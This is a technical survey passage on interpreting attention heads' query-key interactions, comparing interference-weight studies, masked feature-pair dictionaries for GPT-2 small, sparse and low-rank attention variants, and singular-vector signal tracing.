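They first trained a small network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. The only useful weights in this task connect a feature to itself, so any others come from the compression. They propose two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a weight and the value it would ideally have had without the compression. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the model's loss. The definitions can disagree, because a useful weight may still be larger or smaller than its ideal value.

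In a second network trained from a different random start, the useful weights were again clearly positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first. Ignoring small weights fails to separate the two kinds in a harder version of the experiment, where the network had to implement a set of random connections among 128 features with only 16 dimensions. Useful and interference weights overlapped in size there. The same problem should affect query-key pairs, whose weights all have to pass through the 64 dimensions of a head.

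Neither toy network contains attention. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a trained transformer with one layer and four heads. Writing out every direct weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs expands the model's 2.9 million parameters to 331 million weights, of which about 105 million are query-key weights.

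Their clearest example comes from outside attention. The token "IN" has its largest direct output weight on "utions", as if the two formed a word. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse.

Turner and colleagues estimated how much each weight changes the model's output and removed the weights with the smallest estimated effect. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. This worked far better than removing the smallest weights. The model performed badly with only 1% of the weights left. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights lowered the loss on average, most of them by very little. Keeping an estimated 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%.

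These percentages cover all the kinds of weight together, so they don't measure the sparsity of the query-key weights alone. They still indicate far less sparsity than the masked list for GPT-2 small, which keeps less than 0.1% of its pairs. Part of the gap comes from the choice of features. The masking method learns dictionaries specifically to reproduce attention patterns, while Turner and colleagues used individual tokens and positions on both sides of each query-key pair. They suspect a different basis, perhaps one that groups tokens by language or part of speech, would be much sparser. The number of pairs that matter therefore depends on both the head and the features a researcher chooses to pair.

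### Building sparse matching into a model

*Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) imposes sparsity on attention heads instead of looking for it in ordinary ones. In its sparse feature attention, each head keeps only the k largest coordinates of every query and key, by absolute value, and sets the others to zero. A coordinate contributes to the score only if it is nonzero in both vectors. A head of dimension 64 thus has 64 disjoint pairs of coordinates, the most that its rank allows. If tokens use all the coordinates equally often, a query and a key share k²/64 nonzero coordinates on average, or one when k = 8.

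Xie and colleagues trained models from scratch this way and compared them with ordinary models and with models whose queries and keys were half as long. They measured perplexity, for which lower values mean better predictions:

| Model | Ordinary attention | Sparse queries and keys | Half-length queries and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 17.29 | 18.27 (k = 8) | 20.88 |
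| GPT-2, 350 million parameters | 15.03 | 16.78 (k = 8) | 19.89 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 4.66 | 4.81 (k = 16) | 6.03 |

For the Qwen3 model, k is 8 in the paper's discussion but 16 in its table of results. The sparse models use fewer coordinates per token than the models with shorter vectors but lose less quality, so the number of possible matches seems to matter more than the number used at once.

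So a language model can work almost as well when each score depends on a handful of matches. This doesn't show whether ordinary models already work that way. In an ordinary head without rotary position encoding, the individual coordinates of the queries and keys are arbitrary, because any invertible linear change to the queries can be cancelled by a matching change to the keys, leaving every score the same. We therefore have no reason to expect sparsity in those particular coordinates.

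Models trained with ordinary attention also needed further training before they could use the sparse version. Xie and colleagues write that cutting the vectors down almost resets the patterns the model had learned, and they added a penalty to keep each head's output close to the original. After this fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 88.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 89.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method was designed to speed up attention over long texts, and its training does not encourage the remaining coordinates to represent anything a person could name.

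## Training query and key dictionaries and masking their pairs

Xie and colleagues built sparse matching into models from the start. For an existing model, a researcher can instead learn the features and the list of pairs from its attention patterns, as Wynroe and Sharkey did for GPT-2 small in July 2024. They trained one dictionary for a layer's queries and another for its keys, then learned which pairs of features could be removed. The dictionaries of 2,400 features and the masked list of pairs in the previous section come from this work.

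### Step one: learn two dictionaries from the attention pattern

Both dictionaries are transcoders that take the layer-normalised token vector as input. One outputs the queries for all 12 heads in the layer and the other outputs their keys, so each output has 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. Each feature has an encoder direction in the residual stream and a decoder vector in the heads' query or key space.

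The obvious way to train them would be to minimise the squared error on the queries and keys. Wynroe and Sharkey instead compute an attention pattern from the two outputs and compare it with the model's own pattern. Their loss has four parts:

1. the KL divergence between the model's pattern and the pattern from reconstructed queries and reconstructed keys
2. the same divergence with reconstructed queries and the model's real keys
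3. the same divergence with the model's real queries and reconstructed keys
4. a sparsity penalty on the activations in both dictionaries

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is the real attention weight on a key and q is the reconstructed weight, the divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all keys. Errors in very low scores have little effect on it. Take the four keys from the earlier discussion of softmax, with scores of 3.6, 0.6, 0.6 and −6. If the dictionaries produce −10 for the last key, the score is wrong by 4 but the divergence is only about 0.0002. If they produce 1.6 for the second key, the score is wrong by 1 but the divergence is about 0.03, roughly 160 times as large. Squared error on the scores would instead count the first error as larger.

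The second and third losses stop the dictionaries from learning rotated queries and keys. Suppose a query and a key both point along the first axis with length 1, so their score is 1. If the dictionaries rotate both by 90 degrees, the score is still 1, so the first loss doesn't penalize the rotation. The second loss does, because the rotated query has a score of 0 with the real key.

A shared rotation wouldn't change the list of pairs, though, because the pair weights in this method are dot products of decoder vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product the same. The extra losses matter if we want to compare the decoder vectors with the model's real queries and keys. They also help training. In a reply to a commenter, the authors said that runs without these losses still converged, but took longer and ended with slightly worse reconstruction. They thought a better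 training setup could probably make them unnecessary.

The sparsity penalty is L0.5, which is based on the square roots of the activations. One feature at strength 4 gives a penalty of 2, while four features at strength 1 give a penalty of 4. The more common L1 penalty adds up the activations themselves and is 4 in both cases, so L0.5 does more to concentrate activation in a few features.

These dictionaries learn a substitute for W_Q and W_K instead of using them. In the expansion from the first section, a poor dictionary moves more of the score into error terms that a researcher can calculate. Here the pair weights belong to the substitute, so they describe the head only as far as the substitute's attention patterns match the head's.

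### Step two: learn which pairs to keep

For each head, the dot product of a query feature's decoder vector and a key feature's decoder vector gives a pair weight. Over all 12 heads, this gives the 69.1 million entries counted in the previous section. (The post multiplies 2,400 × 2,400 by d_head, but its total requires the number of heads. With a head dimension of 64, the product would be 369 million.)

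Keeping only the largest weights would be misleading because the two features in a pair may never occur in the same text. Even if they do, they may come in the wrong order for one token to attend to the other. Wynroe and Sharkey point out that training may favour large but useless weights. If two features never occur together, placing their vectors close together saves space and does no harm.

They therefore train a mask, an array of the same size that starts with a one in every position. The score for a pair of tokens in a given head becomes

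score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ Mᵢⱼ mᵢⱼ + bias term

where M is the head's array of pair weights and m is its mask. The loss is again the KL divergence from the model's pattern, plus an L0.5 penalty on the mask values. If a pair has little effect on the pattern, nothing opposes the penalty and its mask value falls to zero. The bias term joins the query dictionary's constant to the key features. One commenter asked what it was for. It is the one constant that softmax doesn't cancel.

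The mask can also shrink a pair weight without removing it, as a value of 0.6 does, so the numbers in the final list are fitted twice, once in each step. Each head's array M has a rank of at most 64, but masking can raise the rank, so the final table may describe scores that no single GPT-2 head could compute exactly.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Wynroe and Sharkey applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10. On average, 14 to 20 features were active per token in each dictionary. The mask removed over 99.9% of the array and left between 25,000 and 51,000 entries. Replacing the model's attention patterns with reconstructed ones recovered almost all of the performance lost when the pattern is set to zero. This comparison is lenient because, as they acknowledge, zeroing a layer's pattern harms GPT-2 less than removing other components. The reconstructions were visibly less exact where a head spreads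 its attention over many tokens.

Wynroe and Sharkey checked the features on indirect object identification. They looked at head 10.0, one of the name-movers, and head 10.7, a copy-suppression head, which attends to a name and makes the model less likely to repeat it. The same feature pair was the most active in both heads, and its key feature fires on names. Another query feature fires on titles that a name should follow, and it also raises attention to names. Head 10.0 responds more strongly to some of these query features than to others. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that GPT-2 may have several seemingly redundant name-movers because each specialises in fetching names in different contexts.

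This recovers part of what Wang and colleagues found by hand, but not the part that solves the task. A key feature for names is active on both "Mary" and "John", so it can't by itself explain why the head attends more to "Mary". That difference comes from the signals about the repeated name, and the post doesn't describe a pair that carries them.

In a random sample of features from layer 10, one query feature fires on months and pairs with a key feature for numbers. The head might use this pair to guess the day in a date. Another query feature fires on requests to follow or subscribe, and its key feature fires on similar text that hints at the subject matter, such as videos or news. Most of the sampled features seemed to make sense, but many features and pairs were extremely hard to interpret. The authors also warn that it is easy to see a nonexistent meaning in a feature's top examples,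 and probably easier with a pair.

### How much the mask removes

Between 80% and 95% of the features in both dictionaries died during training, meaning that they stopped activating. A pair with a dead feature contributes nothing, so the mask can remove it for free. The post gives the number of live features for each layer, which lets us separate the two effects:

| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Live entries across 12 heads | Share kept if 25,000 remain | Share kept if 51,000 remain |
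|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,472 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,304 | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,509,840 | 1.7% | 3.4% |

Dead features alone account for 98% to 99% of the 69.1 million entries. Of the remaining entries, the mask keeps between 2% and 11%. The post doesn't give the number of surviving pairs by layer, so the table applies both ends of the post's range to each layer. A footnote in the post puts the sparsity among live features at 80% to 90%, which would mean that the mask keeps 10% to 20% of their entries. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because keeping 10% in layer 10 would leave about 151,000 entries, three times the reported maximum.

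We learn little about attention from the 99.9% figure. The number of live features barely depended on dictionary size, so doubling both dictionaries to 4,800 features would leave roughly the same live pairs in an array four times as large. That would raise the figure to 99.98% without adding to what we know about GPT-2.

The more modest figure is still useful. With 25,000 to 51,000 entries, each head has about 2,100 to 4,300 pairs, and each live query feature interacts with roughly 8 to 30 key features per head. But that is still too many pairs to read quickly, and the description isn't very compact once we include the dictionaries. The encoder directions of the live features contain 317,000 to 565,000 numbers per layer, compared with about 1.13 million free parameters in the original queries and keys.

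Many features may die because attention in a given layer depends on only a few. Wynroe and Sharkey partly favour this explanation, because the number of surviving features was stable across many settings. They also think their training was probably suboptimal. For example, they didn't use resampling, a standard technique that restarts dead features during training.

They also briefly tried training dictionaries on squared error in the queries and keys, and needed about 16,000 features to get comparably good patterns. They see this as further evidence that much of the variation in queries and keys is irrelevant to attention. They hadn't spent much time optimising those runs, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, the choice of loss greatly affects the number of pairs, since 16,000 features per side would give 3.1 billion entries for the layer, 44 times as many.

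### Features that are almost always on

The surviving features are active unusually often. With 14 to 20 features active on each token and only 144 to 524 alive, the average live feature is active on about 3% to 14% of tokens. Dictionary learning normally relies on features being rare, because frequent features with overlapping directions would constantly interfere with each other.

I think overlap in the residual stream is less of a concern than the post suggests. Each dictionary has fewer live features than the 768 dimensions it reads from, so those features could all be orthogonal. The overlap occurs inside each head, where hundreds of features share 64 dimensions.

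The pairs can help explain query features that are unclear from the query dictionary alone. For example, the authors could make no sense of the top examples for one of the densest query features, but in the masked array, one of its strongest partners was a key feature that is active only on the first token of a text. This pair affected several heads. The query feature therefore seems to switch on the default attention to the first token, which would explain why it is active so often.

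### Masked pairs can still matter

The mask can remove pairs that the real head uses, even when reconstruction is good. Suppose one pair adds 5 to a score, another subtracts 5, and the two are always active together in the training text. Removing both leaves the pattern unchanged, so the penalty will remove both. On an unusual text that activates only one, the score would then be wrong by 5. Setting a mask value to zero therefore shows only that a pair is dispensable when all the other masked pairs are gone too.

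Bushnaq, Braun, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, show how serious this can be, although with parts of a model's weights instead of feature pairs. Their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Using a mask, they found six small parts of the network that raised this to 0.895 when everything else was removed. But when an adversary chose which of the supposedly unimportant parts to remove and by how much, the probability fell below 0.0005. They expect the same problem wherever researchers select parts of a network with masks and don't test them adversarially, and the 2024 pair mask had no such test.

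### Cost and scale

The 2024 procedure also starts from the full array, which Wynroe and Sharkey name as a possible obstacle to using it on larger models. For GPT-2 small, the array's 69.1 million entries take up only 276 megabytes at four bytes each. A layer with 32 heads and 16,384 features per side would need 8.6 billion entries, or 34 gigabytes. Training on that one layer would require memory for the array, the mask, the mask's gradients and usually two more arrays for the optimiser, about 172 gigabytes in total.

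Removing dead features before the second step would avoid most of this. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the live array has only 1.5 million entries and takes 6 megabytes. The array's size in larger models depends on how the number of live features grows with model size, and there is no evidence on that. Wynroe and Sharkey wrote that they hadn't trained on other models confidently enough to get any sense of scaling.

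### Allowing each feature only one partner

The number of pairs would stop being a problem if each query feature could interact with only one key feature. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, tried this at Anthropic under the name QK diagonalization. They present it as preliminary work, to be treated like thoughts shared at a lab meeting. A head's queries go through one encoder and its keys through another, and the score is

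score = Σᵢ fᵢ gᵢ

The first query feature is paired only with the first key feature, the second only with the second, and so on. A dictionary of 2,400 features has 2,400 pairs instead of 5.76 million and needs no mask. The encoders were trained to match the attention pattern after softmax, with sparsity penalties on the query activations, the key activations and their products. Another version covered all the heads in a layer, with a learned weight for how much each feature contributes to each head.

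This method didn't work well. The researchers wanted a normalised squared error of about 0.25 or less with far fewer active features than the head dimension, but they struggled to find a setup that achieved both. In almost every variation, around 1,000 features made nearly all of the useful contribution, however many were available. These were induction features, which match the current token to an earlier one like it and attend to the token that came next, as in the "WebM" example. In the single-head experiments, the other features were dead or nearly dead. In the multi-head experiments, they tended to cancel out, with half raising scores and half lowering them.

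The induction features were often more interesting than simple copying. Some matched surnames, others matched words for directions, and one kind matched syllables in words starting with C or K. But Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the architecture is the problem, and that a reasonable number of one-to-one pairs may never reproduce attention patterns.

This doesn't contradict the more encouraging results from GPT-2 small. With 20 active features on each side, a full table has up to 400 products, but at most 20 if every feature has one partner. If a query feature really interacts with 8 to 30 key features in a head, a one-to-one dictionary needs a separate copy of the query feature for each key feature, unless some of the key features can be merged. Jermyn and colleagues moved on to features with several dimensions, where a "pair" is a dot product between two short vectors.

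They had earlier tried training a layer with many more heads than the original to reproduce its output, using a penalty to keep each head simple. The penalty multiplies the sum of the singular values of the head's query-key matrix by the same sum for the matrix that moves information, and raises the product to a power between 1/2 and 1. For example, take a power of 0.75 and let every singular value be 1. Two unrelated rules, each linking one kind of query to one kind of key and moving one piece of information, have a penalty of 1 each as separate heads, or 2 in total. In a single head, their penalty is (2 × 2)^0.75 = 2.8, so the penalty favors separating them. If instead either of two query-key matches should move both pieces of information, splitting this up takes four simple heads with a total penalty of 4, so the penalty favors keeping it as one head at 2.8. Some of the resulting heads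 were interpretable, but the results were always messy and the layer was hard to train.

In a third experiment from the same work, the team trained features that could each draw on the attention patterns of several heads. When they limited each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. If behaviours are spread over heads like this, a count of the pairs in a masked array includes the same interaction several times, once for each head that carries part of it. The team's experiments also suggest that where a head attends is linked to what it moves, but the 2024 dictionaries learn only from where it attends.

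### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) had more success with Lorsa, a layer of many heads, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. In each layer of Pythia-160M, they replaced the 12 heads with about 6,000, of which only the 64 most active contribute on any token. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used about 32,000 heads per layer, with 128 active. Each Lorsa head reads and writes a single direction, so it moves only one kind of information. The heads learn to reproduce the layer's output, not its attention patterns.

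One-dimensional queries and keys would be ideal, according to He and colleagues, but performance fell as they reduced the dimension, and it fell badly below the original 64. They held the number of parameters constant, so the drop wasn't due to having fewer parameters. They settled on full-size queries and keys, with each set shared by a group of 64 Lorsa heads. A layer of Pythia-160M then has 96 distinct query-key matrices, up from 12 in the original.

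Lorsa therefore divides up what attention moves but leaves each query-key matrix about as complicated as before. In one test, the researchers kept the original queries and keys fixed and trained the rest. This left 12.4% of the output variance unexplained, compared with 11.2% when they trained the queries and keys too. They conclude that Lorsa learns something the original matrices don't capture. The gap is small, though, and most of Lorsa's success doesn't seem to depend on new queries and keys.

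We still need pairs of features to explain why a Lorsa head attends where it does. One Lorsa head is an induction head for the word "you". He and colleagues removed sparse autoencoder features from its input to see which ones affected its attention. The query-side features that did were for the current token being "with", "thank", "do" or another word that often comes before "you". The key-side features were for "you" coming after one of those words. Even this very specialised head needs several pairs, one for each preceding word, which may be why a single dimension isn't enough.

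Most of Lorsa's heads were dead too, as were most features in autoencoders trained on the output of attention layers. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) treats the low dimension of those outputs as a general challenge for dictionary learning. It proposes initializing each group of Lorsa heads inside the subspace that one original head uses. This gives some support to the idea that dead features come partly from how attention works, not just from careless training in 2024, but the evidence is about attention outputs rather than queries and keys.

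In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write that attention still has no equivalent of transcoders. They doubt that a sum of one-dimensional heads can approximate every real head. Most units of attention may need only two to six dimensions, which would be manageable, or some may need nearly all of them. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends to whatever the text has marked as relevant, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question or the right label in a sentiment task. Each case uses different features, so a mask would list many unrelated pairs, even though the researchers' best guess is that the head does only one thing.

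### Splitting the weights instead

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the model's own weights instead of training a substitute for the queries and keys. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each reading one direction and writing one direction, plus a small remainder. Training favours decompositions in which only a few pieces are needed on any input and the others can be removed in any combination, including one chosen by an adversary. Multiplying the query pieces by the key pieces then splits the real attention score into contributions from pairs of pieces.

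In one layer of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were alive, giving 720 pairs per head, few enough to examine them all. The model uses rotary position encoding, so each pair's weight depends on distance. One query piece is needed on 96.7% of tokens and one key piece on 99.8%, and their pair is strongest at short distances. Together they make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended there strongly.

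Another query piece responds to verbs like "is" and "seems". Its main partners are a key piece for "it" and one that responds mostly to "there". On many verbs, the query piece is strongly active but can be removed without harm because neither "it" nor "there" appeared earlier. As with the first-token feature in GPT-2, a query piece can be understood only together with its partners. The pairing is crude, however, and often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

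These pairs are part of the model's own weights, which is an advantage over the 2024 dictionaries. The number of live pieces in the whole model also stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 when the researchers allowed up to eight times as many, so it doesn't seem to depend on the capacity they chose. But the model is about half the size of GPT-2 small, and most of the attention scores in the layer they studied involve at least one of the two pieces that are almost always needed.

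Nobody seems to have published a replication of the masking method on a model larger than GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues cite it among earlier attempts that didn't satisfactorily decompose attention spread across heads, and Luger and colleagues omit it from their short review of existing approaches. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues calculated the pairs directly from features in a dictionary they already had, without learning a mask.

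## Splitting a head's query-key matrix into singular-vector pairs

Wynroe and Sharkey trained two dictionaries and a mask to get a list of pairs. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation in linear algebra, computes a list directly from a head's weights, without training. For a GPT-2 head the list has at most 64 pairs, compared with 5.76 million possible pairs for two dictionaries of 2,400 features each. However, SVD finds its directions using only the algebra of the weight matrix, so there is no guarantee that any of them corresponds to something the model represents.

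### Singular value decomposition

SVD rewrites a matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, each made from one direction on the left and one on the right:

W_QK = σ₁ ℓ₁ r₁ᵀ + σ₂ ℓ₂ r₂ᵀ + …

The ℓₖ are the left singular vectors and the rₖ are the right singular vectors. Each vector has length one and is orthogonal to the others in its set. The σₖ are the singular values, which are never negative and by convention run from largest to smallest. The number of nonzero singular values equals the rank of the matrix, so a GPT-2 head has at most 64.

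Putting this sum into the attention score gives

score = Σₖ σₖ (x · ℓₖ)(rₖ · y)

Each term is the product of σₖ, the query token's component along ℓₖ, and the key token's component along rₖ. Each left vector interacts only with the right vector of the same index, so 64 directions on each side give 64 pairs rather than 64² = 4,096.

For example, suppose a head has two-dimensional tokens and its score is 3x₁y₂ + x₂y₁. One singular-vector pair links the first query coordinate to the second key coordinate, with a singular value of 3. The other links the second query coordinate to the first key coordinate, with a singular value of 1. If x = (1, 2) and y = (4, 1), the first pair contributes 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 and the second contributes 1 × 2 × 4 = 8. The pair with the smaller singular value supplies most of the score, because these particular tokens point strongly along its directions. (In a real head,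 the singular vectors rarely line up with the coordinate axes like this.)

A token's component along a singular vector can be positive or negative, unlike a dictionary activation, which is never negative. One pair of singular vectors can therefore raise the attention score for two kinds of match. If names have positive components along both vectors and verbs have negative ones, the pair raises the score between two names or two verbs and lowers it between a name and a verb.

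We saw earlier that the individual coordinates of queries and keys are arbitrary in a head without rotary encoding. Singular vectors avoid this problem because they depend only on the product of the query and key weights. They are unique, apart from flipping the sign of both vectors in a pair, as long as no two singular values are equal. But if two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate their singular vectors by a large angle.

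### Choosing the pairs behind one score

Franco and Crovella applied this decomposition to individual scores in 2024. They decompose the enlarged matrix that absorbs the biases, then calculate the 64 contributions to the score for one query token and one key token. Typically a few contributions are large and positive, and many others are positive or negative. They treat as noise the largest set of contributions whose sum is zero or less, and keep the rest.

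Suppose the contributions are 5.0, 3.0, 0.8, 0.4, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.6, for a score of 7.8. To find the largest set, we start with the negative terms, which sum to −1.4, and add positive terms from the smallest up. Adding 0.4 gives −1.0, and adding 0.8 gives −0.2. Adding 3.0 would give 2.8, so we stop. The two remaining terms, 5.0 and 3.0, sum to 8.0, compared with the true score of 7.8.

The kept terms sum to at least the score, because the discarded terms sum to zero or less. The overshoot is smaller than the smallest kept term, or the rule would have discarded that term too. The overshoot can still be large if the rule keeps only one or two big terms.

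Taken literally, the rule keeps no pairs when the score is zero or negative, because all 64 contributions count as noise. Franco and Crovella also plot the selected pairs for a negative score, presumably after reversing the signs.

### What the rule misses

The rule never keeps a negative contribution to a positive score, so it discards inhibition by construction. For example, a name-mover head might have two relevant singular-vector pairs. One responds to names and adds 8 to the score on both "Mary" and "John". The other responds to the repeated name, and adds 0 on "Mary" and −5 on "John". The scores are 8 and 3, and "Mary" gets 99% of the attention. For both tokens, the rule keeps only the name pair and discards the only pair that distinguishes them. Franco and Crovella noticed this problem, and write that negative terms matter for when a head does not attend and that the output seems to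 depend on a balance between a few strongly positive and a few strongly negative terms.

Using relative attention instead of the raw score fixes this example. With two keys, relative attention on "Mary" is the difference between their scores. The name pair contributes 0 to this difference and the repeated-name pair contributes 5, so the rule would keep the repeated-name pair. But it would still discard any pair that lowers relative attention on the attended token.

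The other problem is that the rule returns short lists even for random numbers. Suppose the 64 contributions are independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their total then has a standard deviation of 8. The rule keeps one or two terms when the total is 2, four or five when it is 8, and about nine when it is 16. The total exceeds 16 only about 2% of the time. We'd therefore expect a list of "20 or fewer out of 64" from noise, and even a list of two or three means little if the total is small relative to the spread of the contributions.

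This is why a low count needs a control, such as the random rotation of singular vectors that Franco, Loughridge and Crovella added in 2026. The 2024 work had no such control for its counts.

### Tracing the signal to earlier heads

After choosing the pairs, Franco and Crovella project the query token onto the kept left singular vectors and the key token onto the kept right ones. They call these projections signals. In the example with seven contributions, each signal has two dimensions, and the two signals alone produce the score of 8.0. The remainders of the two token vectors produce the other −0.2. One token's signal and the other token's remainder contribute nothing together, because the singular vectors are at right angles to each other.

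Since the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, we can check which earlier heads wrote along the kept directions. For an earlier head with output o at the query token, Franco and Crovella calculate

c = Σ √σₖ (ℓₖ · o), summed over the kept pairs

The method uses rₖ in place of ℓₖ for the key token. The square root divides each singular value equally between the two sides. For each token, the method keeps the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the sum of all contributions. It then repeats the procedure for each of those heads that puts more than half of its attention on one token. The result is a graph of which heads sent signals to which others. Building the graph takes one run of the model on the text, without the altered prompts that most circuit-tracing methods need.

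The number c leaves out the other token, so it isn't a share of the attention score. Suppose the kept pairs have singular values of 4 and 1, and an earlier head writes 0.5 along ℓ₁ and 1 along ℓ₂. Both directions add 1 to c. But if the key token has a component of 3 along r₁ and 1 along r₂, the earlier head contributes 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6 to the score through the first pair and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 through the second. The formula therefore relies heavily on the selection rule to remove pairs where the key token has only a small component along r.

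### The 2024 results on GPT-2 small

Franco and Crovella ran the procedure on 256 indirect-object prompts, using Wang and colleagues' 15 templates and 106 names. They considered only cases where a head put more than 50% of its attention on a single token other than the first. The rule usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 pairs, and often just 2 or 3. The number depended on what the head does:

| Head | Function | Pairs kept |
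|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Attends to the previous token | Mostly one |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | About six, used consistently |
| 9.9 | Name-mover | A larger set, with 12 that recur in at least 100 cases |
| 3.0 | Attends to an earlier copy of the same token | A broad set |

This pattern makes sense because recognising the previous token may take only one direction that encodes position, while checking whether two tokens are identical means comparing them along every available direction. A long list doesn't imply complicated behaviour, since head 3.0's rule is just "attend to the same word".

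Franco and Crovella found similarly short lists outside these prompts, in the first 21 tokens of 256 texts from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. But this is weak evidence, because the rule also gives short lists for noise. The repeated use of the same pairs is somewhat better evidence, though it is weakened because the prompts came from 15 templates, and similar tokens produce similar contributions whether or not the pairs mean anything.

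The 12 recurring pairs in head 9.9 seem to represent names. When Franco and Crovella projected tokens onto the right singular vectors of these pairs, the size of the projection cleanly separated names from other words. But like the name feature in the masked dictionaries, these pairs don't explain why the head prefers "Mary" to "John".

The selection also made tracing much cleaner. With all 64 pairs, many earlier heads had high values of c for name-movers 9.9 and 10.0, and the S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had identified didn't stand out. With only the kept pairs, head 8.6 stood out for both name-movers, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also stood out for 9.9.

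Franco and Crovella tested whether the traced signals affect the model's answer by removing them one connection at a time. They subtracted the part of an earlier head's output that lay in the kept subspace, then measured how much the model still preferred the indirect object to the subject. They also tried adding a second copy of the signal instead. They applied these changes either "globally", so that every later component received the changed output, or "locally", so that only the one receiving head did.

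With some exceptions, removing a signal made the model worse at the task and boosting it made the model better. Connections with more weight in the graph generally had larger effects. The changes to the token vector were tiny, with the cosine similarity between the original and changed vectors generally above 0.999 in the local tests. The control made the same changes along an equal number of the receiving head's other singular vectors, chosen at random. This is a weak control because the rule had already set those pairs aside as adding little to the score.

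Head 9.6, another name-mover, is an exception. Locally removing its incoming signals lowered its attention scores, as expected, but raised the model's preference for the right name. Larger drops in the scores came with larger increases in that preference. So the pairs can correctly explain where a head attends even when our account of how that attention affects the model's output is wrong.

Franco and Crovella also compared their graph with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by intervening on the model. They kept only connections that appeared more than 170 times over the 256 prompts, which left 21 heads. Eleven of these were in the known circuit, a precision of 11/21 = 0.52. Because the trace started from the three name-movers, only 16 of the known heads could have appeared, so recall was 11/16 = 0.69. These figures depend on the cutoff of 170, and the known circuit may be incomplete.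 For example, the fuller trace includes head 2.8, which attends to the verb. This head isn't in the known circuit, but removing its outgoing signals affected performance.

The 2024 trace left out MLPs, and its authors called their own selection rule perhaps too permissive. They have since changed the method twice.

### Two revisions

In 2025, Franco and Crovella switched from decomposing scores to decomposing relative attention. Their poster describes the new selection as the smallest set of singular vectors that sums to the total. If "sums to" means reaching or exceeding the total, as in the group's 2026 definition, this rule is equivalent to the old one, because removing the largest set that sums to zero or less always leaves the smallest set that sums to at least the total. They also selected earlier components in the same way, as the smallest set whose contributions to the chosen subspace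 add up to the relative attention.

The new method found a degree of coordination across heads that the paper calls surprising. Some singular vectors are nearly identical in many heads, and these shared directions are the control signals behind the attention sinks described earlier. Listing the pairs separately for each head would count the same direction many times.

In 2026, Franco, Rohr and colleagues introduced ACC++, which replaced the selection rule. The earlier versions chose a set of directions and then a set of components, so they included every combination of the two. ACC++ instead treats each combination of one component and one direction as a separate candidate. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 has about 118 components before it (the embeddings, 108 heads and 9 MLPs), which gives around 7,500 candidates on each side. ACC++ chooses among them with the softmax-based removal procedure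 described earlier.

The resulting graphs have far fewer connections. On the indirect object task, the average fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most of the remaining signals use a single singular direction. Franco, Rohr and colleagues report that the graphs still overlap strongly with known circuits, although smaller graphs aren't necessarily more accurate.

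The researchers also had one language model write a short description of each signal and a second model judge whether the description fit. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often on texts where the signal was strong than on random texts. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This is a fairly low bar, because the researchers say the test separates signal from noise without measuring how good a description is. The lower percentages in the larger models are discouraging for anyone hoping to use the method on large models, although three models from different families can't establish a trend with size.

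### Lists from weights and lists from inputs

A head's 64 singular-vector pairs depend only on its weights, so ranking them by singular value gives the same list for every text. Franco and Crovella's rule gives a separate list for each pair of tokens, and a singular-vector pair with a small singular value can come first, as in the two-dimensional example above. Such a list is what we need to explain why the head attended to "Mary" in one sentence, but it is less useful for describing the head as a whole. To do that, we'd have to pool the lists over a lot of text, and the pooled list can be much longer than any single one. Head 4.11 would still have about one singular-vector pair, but other heads would have more. For example, when the four heads in the table are not attending strongly to one token, each uses a small set of pairs completely different from its usual set.

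Lists that depend on the input can also show that a model does the same task in different ways. Franco, Rohr and colleagues found that the circuits in GPT-2 small cluster by the order of the two names, with different signals reaching the same heads. Ge and colleagues had seen a similar difference with dictionary features on a single pair of prompts. In Pythia, the circuits depended more on small changes in wording.

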